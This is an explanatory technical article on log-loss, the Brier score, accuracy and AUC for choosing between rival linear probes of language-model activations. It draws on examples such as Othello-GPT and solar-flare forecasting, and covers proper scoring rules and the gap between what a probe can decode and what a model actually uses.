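# Log-loss, Brier score, accuracy and AUC for choosing between rival linear probes

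## What does it mean for one concept's probe to beat another's?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a neural network's internal state whether a concept applies to the network's input. In a language model, that state is an *activation*, the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). Researchers have trained probes for parts of speech, sentiment, truthfulness and many other concepts. When two concepts both seem plausible as descriptions of the same activations, researchers often train a probe for each and take the concept whose probe scores better to be the better description. But several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two probes differently.

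### Building and scoring a probe

A researcher first runs a set of texts through the model, stores an activation for each, and labels it 1 if the concept applies to the text (a positive example) or 0 if it does not (a negative example). The share of positive examples is the *base rate*.

A standard choice of probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the resulting score s through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

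s = w·h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The output p serves as the probability that the concept applies. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.4, −1) and a constant of 0.1. The score is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, and p is about 0.69. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this form to look for pragmatic features in Japanese-English models. Training searches for the weights and constant that minimise log-loss on labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models encode which of two events causes the other, uses a penalised probe of this kind.

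The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and some probes consist only of a direction. The simplest such direction is the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. If the positives average (3, 1) and the negatives (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1), and a new activation (2, 0) gets a score of 4, which is not a probability. The midpoint between the two means scores 2.5, so a researcher who put the threshold there would call the new activation positive. The direction supplies neither a threshold nor a probability scale, which limits the metrics that apply to it.

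A probe's score on its training examples means little. A linear probe on activations of 512 numbers has 513 adjustable values, so it can fit any labelling of 513 activations, even a random one, barring coincidental alignments among them. Researchers therefore set some examples aside before training and score the probe on those, a procedure called a *held-out test*. The split needs care when some examples are near-duplicates. *Causal Tongue-Tie* pairs the question whether A causes B with the question whether B causes A, and keeps both on the same side of the split so that no probe trains on the reverse of a test question. A held-out score also needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Common baselines are the score from always predicting the most frequent label and the score of a probe on the same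 network with random weights.

Four metrics concern us:

- Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the label that occurred, averaged over examples.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the 0/1 label.
- Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a fixed threshold, usually a probability of 0.5.
- AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half.

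Lower values are better for log-loss and the Brier score, and higher values are better for accuracy and AUC. For the activation with p = 0.69, if the concept applies, the example contributes 0.37 to the log-loss and 0.10 to the Brier score, and it counts as correct. If the concept doesn't apply, it contributes 1.17 and 0.48, and it counts as an error. AUC compares pairs of examples, so it has no value for a single one. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software package for probing, lists accuracy and log-loss (also called cross-entropy) as the usual choices. Log-loss and the Brier score are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that no output gives a better expected score than the true probability.

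### Two kinds of contest

Sometimes both probes predict the same labels. A researcher might compare a logistic-regression probe for "true" with a difference-of-means direction on a thousand factual statements marked true or false. The examples, base rate and task difficulty are the same for both, so any gap in the score reflects only the probes and sampling noise. The difficulties here come from the metrics. One probe may rank the statements better while the other gives better-scaled probabilities, so AUC and log-loss can disagree. The researcher then has to decide whether to count bad scaling that a simple refit would fix.

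In other contests, the two concepts give the same activations different labels. For example, the rival to "this statement is true" might be "most people believe this statement". A popular misconception is labeled 0 for truth and 1 for belief, so the two probes have different prediction tasks. If L is the metric, p a probe's outputs and y the labels, a same-label contest compares L(p_A, y) with L(p_B, y), while a different-label contest compares L(p_A, y_A) with L(p_B, y_B). A gap in the second case may come from the probes or from the labels. One concept may be much rarer, and always answering "no" is 95% accurate for a concept that applies to one example in twenty. The two sets of labels may also agree on nearly every example, so that the comparison depends on the few where they differ. As in same-label contests, the metrics can disagree about which probe is better.

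Much of the older probing literature instead held the concept fixed and varied the activations, to learn which layer or model encoded a concept such as part of speech most readably. Belinkov notes that a few studies found such rankings stable across probe types, but that the rankings could reverse under *selectivity*, which is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on random labels.

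### The Othello case

The best-known example in the field, Othello-GPT, includes both kinds of contest. Othello is a board game on 64 squares in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of squares, yet its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time.

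To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, got 1.7% wrong. They concluded that any representation the model had of the board did not have a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear probe but changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, so they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Black discs were "mine" and white discs "yours" on odd-numbered moves, and the reverse on even-numbered moves. They trained on 3.5 million games and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. The table gives percentage accuracy at four of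 the eight depths they examined.

| Probe | Labels | 1st depth | 2nd | 5th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained model | (baseline) | 37.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The linear and non-linear probes for black and white predict the same labels, while the two linear probes on the trained model predict different ones. Li and colleagues' own linear probes for black and white had done slightly better, at almost 80%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained another Othello model and found the same pattern. Their linear probes scored about 75% for black or white at every layer, and between 90.8% and 99.5% for mine or yours, with the score rising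 across layers.

By Li and colleagues' count, a constant answer of "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. A classifier that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would therefore reach about 52.95 + 47.05/2 = 76.5%, close to the linear probes' 75%. A linear probe could not recover colour because a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so black and white discs look alike on average along the mine-or-yours direction. A non-linear probe can compute the colour by combining that direction with information about whose turn it is. On this account, the non-linear probe itself did part of the computation behind its 98.7% accuracy.

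Nanda and colleagues warned about "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at the board would naturally describe it in terms of black and white, but a researcher who tried only those labels would have reached the wrong conclusion about linearity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, location, definition of the feature and dataset.

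The choice of metric was not a concern in this comparison. At the seventh depth, the linear black-or-white probe erred on 25.2% of squares and the mine-or-yours probe on 0.4%. When a three-way probe picks the wrong class, it has assigned the right class a probability of at most one half, so its log-loss on that square is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The black-or-white probe's average log-loss therefore cannot fall below 0.252 × 0.69 ≈ 0.17. For the mine-or-yours probe to have a higher average, it would have to assign the right class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ on each of its rare mistakes, or only about 84% on the squares it got right. Training on millions of games makes both unlikely. The change of labels also caused little trouble, because it left empty squares unchanged, so always answering "empty" scores the same on both tasks.

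When the gap is smaller, accuracy no longer fixes the ranking by log-loss. If one probe reaches 90% accuracy and its rival 91% on 1,000 held-out examples, the difference is ten examples, and the standard error on each figure is about one percentage point. The lowest possible log-loss for the weaker probe falls to 0.10 × 0.69 = 0.069. The stronger probe's log-loss exceeds that if it typically gives the right label a probability below 46% on its mistakes, as almost any probe will. The choice of metric may therefore decide which concept's probe wins. Nanda and colleagues switched metrics for a lopsided concept. Few squares flip on any one move, so for "flipped" against "not flipped" they reported the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged squares that had flipped against the share of flipped squares that the probe caught.

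### Decodability and use

A concept is *decodable* from activations if a probe predicts it well on held-out examples. All four metrics compare a probe's outputs with labels, and none of them measures what the language model does next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. So if "the better account of the activations" means the concept that the model computes with, a better score cannot establish it. Establishing it requires an intervention, which changes the activation to test whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the concept.

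Nanda and colleagues intervened on the model by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations to alter one square of the encoded board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. For flipped discs, the average number of errors fell from 2.723 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, so the model does use the board state. But the result hardly separates mine-or-yours from black-or-white, because turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" on a given move also changes its colour. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts activations by gradient descent until the non-linear black-or-white probe's output changes, left an average of 0.12 errors. Better evidence for mine-or-yours comes from the network's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the move sequence. Nanda and colleagues found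 heads that attended only to one player's moves, with the player alternating each turn.

In the same game, Hazineh and colleagues showed that a probe can accurately recover information the model doesn't use. Their mine-or-yours probes were most accurate, at 99.5%, in the last layers, yet interventions in the last two layers had no effect on the next move, while interventions in the middle layers did. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one where the model didn't use the information. A one-layer version of the model also encoded the board linearly without using it. Conversely, a model can use information that probes recover poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer activations between images flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information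 there.

The evidence from language models is similar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They found that probing performance did not correlate with how much the model's word predictions depended on the property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13% to 27% of the model's True/False answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. They tested only one probe on one model, and the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% on held-out statements, so the ordering is more reliable than the sizes.

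Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour may survive the removal of a concept because the model holds a second copy of the information or has another route to the answer. They consider it proper to use probes to establish that a concept is present or to compare how strongly different layers encode it, but improper to claim from a probe alone that the model uses the concept.

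## Why do log-loss and the Brier score reward honest probabilities?

A probe's output of 0.7 is right if the concept applies to 70% of the texts with similar activations. You can't check this from a single label, because 0.9 would have looked better if the concept applies to that text, and 0.2 would have looked better if it doesn't. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023) likewise defines the ideal prediction as the distribution of the outcome given the information in the features, which for a probe are the numbers in the activation. A factual statement is either true or false, but its activation may not contain enough information to determine which. The true probability describes the uncertainty that remains given the activation.

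Let p be this true probability and q the probability the probe reports, which is the output of the logistic function. The researcher observes only labels of 0 and 1, never p, so a useful score has to favour values of q close to p without using p.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule assigns a cost S(q, y) to the report q when the label turns out to be y. Suppose that y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The rule is *proper* if no report has a lower expected cost than p:

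E[S(p, y)] ≤ E[S(q, y)] for every q

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, for an event with probability p, every report other than p has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write that if forecasters can improve their scores by shading their forecasts, the evaluator can't tell who is being truthful. A probe has no beliefs to misreport, but an improper score can still lead away from p, whether it is used to train the probe or to choose between probes.

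Some natural-looking scores are improper, such as the absolute error, which is the distance between q and the label. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for p = 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4q. The honest report of 0.7 therefore has an expected error of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.30 from reporting 1. A researcher who compared probes by mean absolute error would favour one that rounded every probability to 0 or 1 over one that reported honest probabilities.

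### The expected scores

Squaring the error removes this incentive. With probability p the label is 1 and the Brier score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p the label is 0 and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

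The expected log-loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). It also splits into two parts. One is the *entropy* of the label,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which measures how uncertain the label is. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when p is one half. The other part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p to q,

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

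Adding the entropy of p to the divergence D(p‖q) cancels the terms in ln p and ln(1 − p) and leaves the expected log-loss. The divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. This gives −D(p‖q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0, with equality only at q = p. The expected log-loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, so log-loss is strictly proper too.

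When two probes predict the same labels from the same activations, p(1 − p) and H(p) are the same for both. The difference between their expected Brier scores therefore equals the difference between their mean squared distances from p, even though p is unknown. If the two probes have different labels to predict, these terms generally do not cancel.

Here are the expected scores of several reports when p = 0.7:

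| Report q | Brier score | Log-loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2725 | 0.738 | 30% |
| 0.51 | 0.2461 | 0.685 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.935 | 70% |
| 1.00 | 0.3000 | infinite | 70% |

The honest report has the lowest Brier score and log-loss. But every report above 0.5, honest or not, has the same accuracy, because they all lead to the answer "positive", which is right 70% of the time. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report maximizes expected accuracy but so do many dishonest ones.

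If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.45 and 0.95 have the same expected Brier score because they are equally far from 0.7. Expected log-loss is lower for 0.45, while expected accuracy is higher for 0.95. An overconfident probe can also score worse than one that has learned nothing. Although 0.95 is on the correct side of the threshold, its expected Brier score and log-loss are both worse than those of a constant report of 0.5, which would score 0.25 and 0.693.

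*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Leonard Savage with a theorem about the lowest expected cost that any report can achieve, plotted against p. For a proper rule this curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, and every concave curve belongs to some proper rule. The expected cost of a fixed report q is a straight line in p, which touches the curve at p = q and never goes below it. For the Brier score the curve is p(1 − p). The line for a report of 0.95 touches it at a height of 0.0475, with a slope of −0.9. Following the line back to p = 0.7 adds 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, which gives the 0.2725 in the table. For the error rate, the curve is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Every report above 0.5 has the same line, 1 − p, so all these reports have the same expected error rate.

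Log-loss and the Brier score favor honest probabilities on average, but a worse report can score better in a small sample. Suppose one probe reports 0.7 and another reports 0.95 for the same 20 activations, each of which has a 0.7 probability of a positive label. The overconfident probe gets the better Brier score if at least 17 of the 20 labels are positive, which happens about 11% of the time. It gets the better log-loss if at least 18 are positive, which happens about 4% of the time. With 200 activations, it almost never does better on either score.

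### Proper rules as sums of threshold losses

The formulas for log-loss and the Brier score look unrelated, but both arise from adding up the costs of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that someone calls an activation positive whenever the probe's report is at least a threshold t, and pays t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes this *threshold loss* as

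L_t(q, y) = y(1 − t)·1{q < t} + (1 − y)t·1{q ≥ t}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With these costs, t is the right place for the threshold. Calling an activation positive has an expected cost of (1 − p)t, calling it negative has an expected cost of p(1 − t), and the positive call is cheaper exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.2, for example, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, so it pays to call an activation positive whenever its probability is above 20%.

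Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple two-decision problem as special cases. His work is the source of a general formula. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for two labels is a weighted sum of threshold losses:

S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) L_t(q, y) dt, with w(t) ≥ 0

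The weight w(t) sets how much decisions at threshold t count. If w(t) is positive almost everywhere between 0 and 1, the rule is strictly proper.

The Brier score has the constant weight w(t) = 2. When the label is 1, a report of q causes a miss at every threshold above q, so the loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². When the label is 0, the same report causes a false alarm at every threshold up to q, so the loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is q². *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), a paper on medical risk prediction, gives the equivalent result that half the expected Brier score is the plain average of the expected threshold losses.

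Log-loss gives each threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). For a label of 1, the factor 1 − t cancels, and the integral of 1/t from q to 1 is −ln q. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9, about 101 at 0.99 and about 1,001 at 0.999, and it rises in the same way towards 0. The total weight is infinite, so log-loss is a weighted sum but not a weighted average. The error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, has all its weight at t = 0.5.

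The weights explain the scores for p = 0.7. Reports of 0.70 and 0.95 lead to different decisions only at thresholds t between those values. At these thresholds, the overconfident report gives a positive call, with an expected loss of 0.3t, and the honest report gives a negative call, with an expected loss of 0.7(1 − t). The overconfident report's excess loss is therefore t − 0.7. Summing this excess over the range gives the gap in each score, which is 0.0625 for the Brier score, with its constant weight of 2, and 0.324 for log-loss, with its own weight. The gap in accuracy is zero because the threshold 0.5 lies outside the range. A report of 0.45 leads to mistaken decisions between 0.45 and 0.70, where the log-loss weight never exceeds 4.8, so its extra log-loss is only 0.127.

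The same argument proves that every such sum is proper, because a dishonest report that changes a decision never lowers the expected loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts into one, checks the formula for the log score numerically. The check measures how far a simple average of forecasts fell behind an oracle in a simulated betting game. The gap was 0.0891 bits per round, whether calculated from the bets or from the weighted sum of excess losses over all thresholds.

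Merkle and Steyvers use a family of weights, which Buja and colleagues introduced, that connects the three metrics:

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1)

Setting α = β = 0 gives log-loss, and α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score, which ranks probes just as the Brier score does. As α and β grow together, the weight concentrates around 0.5 and the rule approaches accuracy. When α and β differ, the rule treats misses and false alarms unequally. Even a strictly proper rule can then be nearly useless for distinguishing some forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers note that with α = 30 and β = 90, constant forecasts of 0.5 and 0.85 receive practically equal scores.

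### When strictly proper rules disagree

Both log-loss and the Brier score favour the true probability over any other report, but two rival probes will usually both miss it. How bad each miss is depends on the weights. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give a clear example from solar physics. Several agencies issue daily probabilities that the sun will produce a flare above a given strength. On 577 days in 2016 and 2017, flares of class C1.0 or stronger occurred 30.3% of the time. The scores of four of the forecasts, with a constant forecast of 30.3% for comparison, were as follows:

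| Forecast | Brier score | Log-loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |
| Constant 30.3% | 0.211 | 0.614 | 0.303 |

ASSA beats MCSTAT on the Brier score and, narrowly, on the error rate. But on at least one day it gave a probability of 0 to a flare that occurred, or of 1 to a flare that didn't, and a single such day makes the mean log-loss infinite. ASSA's log-loss is therefore worse than that of a forecaster who gave the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, every day. One day can add at most 1/577, or about 0.0017, to the mean Brier score, so the same mistake barely affects ASSA's Brier score.

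MCSTAT and ASSA also differ in the thresholds at which they do well. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted each forecast's mean threshold loss against the threshold, which they call a *Murphy curve*. MCSTAT had the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and ASSA had the lower loss above 0.50. A user who needs a warning even when a flare is fairly unlikely would do better with MCSTAT, and one who acts only on probable flares would do better with ASSA. Which forecast gets the better proper score overall therefore depends on how that score weights the thresholds.

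The result was more extreme for rarer events, flares of class M1.0 or stronger, which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days. The NICT forecast, which issued only the probabilities 0 and 1, had the best Brier score of the 17 forecasts by a wide margin, but Dimitriadis and colleagues report an infinite log-loss for it. Most of the forecasts had a worse log-loss than the constant forecast.

In theory, a logistic-regression probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, although computer arithmetic rounds the output to 1 once the score w·h + b exceeds about 37. Its log-loss on a confident mistake is therefore finite but can be very large. If the label is 0, the log-loss is about 10 at a score of 10 and about 20 at a score of 20, while the Brier score is close to 1 in both cases. Among 1,000 examples, one mistake at a score of 20 raises the mean log-loss by 0.02 and the mean Brier score by 0.001. Two good probes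 may differ by less than 0.02 in log-loss, so a single mislabelled example can change which one has the lower log-loss.

Software often avoids infinite scores by moving probabilities of 0 and 1 slightly inward, and the size of that adjustment affects the result. On one of the 577 days, replacing a mistaken 0 with 0.01 would add 0.008 to the mean log-loss, while using 10⁻¹⁵ would add 0.060. For comparison, the gap between SIDC and MCSTAT is 0.072. A researcher who reports log-loss for a probe with extreme outputs should therefore state the size of the adjustment.

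### Selten's objection and the case for log-loss

The economist Reinhard Selten argued against the log score because of how it treats extreme probabilities. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he wrote that it rests on an unacceptable value judgment, that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He also objected to treating a mistaken probability of zero as an "unforgivable sin".

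If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, forecasting 1 in 100,000 adds 0.0036 to the expected log-loss, about as much as forecasting 0.46 when the true probability is 0.5. Under the Brier score, the second error adds about 1,600 times as much as the first. Selten's complaint has some force for probes, because a test set of 1,000 examples is too small to show whether an output of 1 in 100,000 is too low by a factor of 100. Such outputs mostly reflect how the logistic curve extends beyond the data, yet any one that turns out to be wrong has a large effect on the log-loss.

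Supporters of the log score have several replies, one of which is *locality*, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving that the log score is the only proper rule with this property, provided that the score is a differentiable function of that probability. McCutcheon shows that the differentiability condition is unnecessary.

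Locality matters only with three or more possible outcomes. A probe that classifies Othello squares as mine, yours or empty might give the correct class a probability of 0.6. Its log-loss is 0.51 however it divides the remaining 0.4. The three-class Brier score, which adds the squared errors for all the classes, is 0.24 if the wrong classes get 0.2 each and 0.32 if one of them gets all 0.4. With only two labels, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score is also local, and locality gives no reason to prefer log-loss for a yes-or-no probe.

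The likelihood argument for log-loss applies to two labels. If the examples are independent, the probability that a probe gives to the whole set of test labels is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one. The total log-loss is minus the logarithm of that product. The probe with the lower log-loss is therefore the one that gave the observed labels a higher probability, which is the usual statistical criterion for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses.

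The Brier score can favour the probe that gave the correct labels a lower joint probability. Suppose probe A assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 to the correct labels of four examples, while probe B always assigns 0.5. The joint probability of the labels is 0.036 under A and 0.0625 under B, or 1.7 times as high under B. B therefore has the better mean log-loss, 0.69 against 0.83. Yet A has the better Brier score, 0.233 against 0.25, and the better accuracy, 75% against 50%. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) also favours the log score for ranking forecasters. He finds that the Brier score and a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, do poorly by comparison.

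Likelihood scores a probe exactly as it stands, including its confidence, but a researcher may care only about the direction the probe has found. In this example, probe B ignores the activations, so it has not found the concept. It still wins because A was far too confident once, and a less confident version of A might have beaten it.

With logarithms to base 2, log-loss also measures the number of bits that an ideal code based on the probe's probabilities would need for the labels, and the bits for separate examples add up. Reporting 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7 adds an average of 0.47 bits per example. Brier scores also add up over examples, but their total isn't a code length. Log-loss is infinite when a probe gives the true label a probability of 0, just as a gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on outcomes that seem certain loses everything the first time one fails to occur.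 Forecasting platforms use both scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Choosing the weights

Log-loss and the Brier score are not interchangeable, because they can rank the same forecasters differently. Older studies had suggested that the choice hardly mattered, since popular scoring rules gave similar rankings. Merkle and Steyvers compared the two scores for ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events in a public forecasting project, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster who tended to give extreme probabilities came third on the Brier score and last on log-loss, and the person who came first on log-loss came fourth on the Brier score. Ten forecasters are too few to show how common such reversals are.

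The results varied less in a larger comparison from the same project. Merkle and Steyvers counted how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the average forecast on the questions they had answered. Under the Brier score, 519 did. The proportion stayed just above 80% for every rule they tried that treated the two outcomes symmetrically, including log-loss. With a rule that emphasised low probabilities (α = 0.4, β = 3.45), the number fell to 333, just over half. The result here depended far more on whether the weights favoured one side than on how sharply they rose at the extremes.

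They recommend first deciding how much weight to give a false alarm relative to a miss, then trying several rules that share that weighting. If a false alarm gets between about 20% and 80% of the combined weight, they expect the choice among those rules to have little effect, though they allow for exceptions. The advice suits a probe that someone will use as a detector, because its mistakes have consequences. It is harder to apply when the question is which concept explains the activations, because nobody acts on the individual outputs and there is no obvious way to set the weights.

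A Murphy curve can show whether the choice of proper score matters. The researcher computes each probe's mean threshold loss at, for example, 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, using the same held-out outputs and labels as the other metrics. If one curve is lower at every threshold between 0 and 1, its probe wins under every proper rule, as NOAA does against ASSA in the solar-flare data. This grid can miss a crossing near 0 or 1, where log-loss has most of its weight, so the researcher should also look at the most confident mistakes. If the curves cross, the researcher has to say which thresholds matter for the claim before using a proper score to choose between the probes.

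## What does AUC measure, and why does it ignore calibration and base rates?

AUC depends only on how a probe's scores rank the examples, so unlike log-loss and the Brier score, it can be used on a probe that consists only of a direction.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a probe scores three positive examples at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative examples at 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each positive with each negative gives six pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores both negatives, while the positives at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore only the negative at 0.2. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 4/6, or 0.667. If the second positive had scored 0.7, it would have tied with a negative. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so AUC would be 4.5/6, or 0.75.

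For n₁ positives with scores sᵢ and n₀ negatives with scores sⱼ, the formula is

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1{sᵢ > sⱼ} + ½·1{sᵢ = sⱼ}]

AUC is 1 when a probe scores every positive above every negative, and 0.5 when it gives every example the same score, since every pair is then tied. Reversing a probe's direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2. If all the labels are the same, there are no pairs of a positive and a negative to compare, so AUC is undefined. This can easily happen in small samples of a rare concept. At a base rate of 5%, a random set of 20 examples contains no positives 36% of the time.

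AUC stands for the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the hit rate (the share of positives above the threshold) against the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives above it) as the threshold is lowered. In the example, the hit rate rises to 1/3 at a threshold of 0.9, the false-alarm rate rises to 1/2 at 0.7, the hit rate reaches 1 at 0.4, and the false-alarm rate reaches 1 at 0.2. The curve is therefore 1/3 high over the left half of the plot and 1 high over the right half, so the area under it is 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.667, the same as the pair count. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes this area as an average hit rate that treats all false-alarm rates as equally likely.

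Probe studies often use AUC, which many write as AUROC. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a linear error probe at every layer of a model and selects the layer with the highest mean AUC in five-fold cross-validation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use, and calculates AUC from the raw projections of activations onto it, without using probabilities. Its directions reached at least 0.7 on 100 examples of each kind, while random directions averaged near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The AUCs of the random directions were also tightly concentrated around 0.5, which is better evidence that they carry no information than the average alone, since a direction with an AUC of 0.8 and another with 0.2 would also average 0.5.

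### Two changes that leave AUC the same

The table shows how copying each negative in the example ten times, or rescaling the probe's outputs, affects the four metrics. Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Case | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3 positives, 2 negatives | 0.667 | 60% | 0.212 | 0.592 |
| Each negative copied ten times | 0.667 | 52% | 0.253 | 0.687 |
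| Original, weights and constant doubled | 0.667 | 60% | 0.258 | 0.696 |
| Original, constant raised by 1 | 0.667 | 80% | 0.215 | 0.642 |

Copying the negatives lowers the base rate from 60% to 13%. There are now 60 pairs, of which 40 are in the right order, so AUC doesn't change. The ROC curve doesn't change either, because the hit rate depends only on the positives and the false-alarm rate only on the negatives. The Brier score rises, because the mean squared error is 0.177 for the positives and 0.265 for the negatives, and copying the negatives gives them more weight in the average. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) proves in general that AUC for a single class does not depend on the class balance, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

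That condition matters because AUC depends on what kind of negatives there are, though not on how many. If the researcher had added 18 easy negatives that all scored 0.1, instead of copying the existing ones, 58 of the 60 pairs would have been in the right order and AUC would have risen to 0.967.

The changes in the last two rows of the table alter the probe's outputs but not their order. Doubling the weights and the constant of a logistic-regression probe doubles every log-odds, which moves the output of 0.9 to 0.988 and the output of 0.7 to 0.845. This pushes outputs away from 0.5, even when they are on the wrong side of it, and the probe does slightly worse than a constant output of 0.5 on both proper scores. Raising the constant by 1 moves the positive at 0.4 above the threshold, which improves accuracy but worsens both proper scores. Neither change affects AUC, and neither does applying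 any other strictly increasing function f to the outputs, because f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, so every pair keeps its order and every tie remains a tie.

AUC therefore measures *discrimination*, how well the scores separate positives from negatives, and ignores *calibration*, how well the stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. A forecast can do well on one and poorly on the other. Among the solar-flare forecasts, ASSA had a better Brier score than MCSTAT, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found that ASSA was well calibrated and discriminated poorly, while MCSTAT discriminated better and was badly calibrated.

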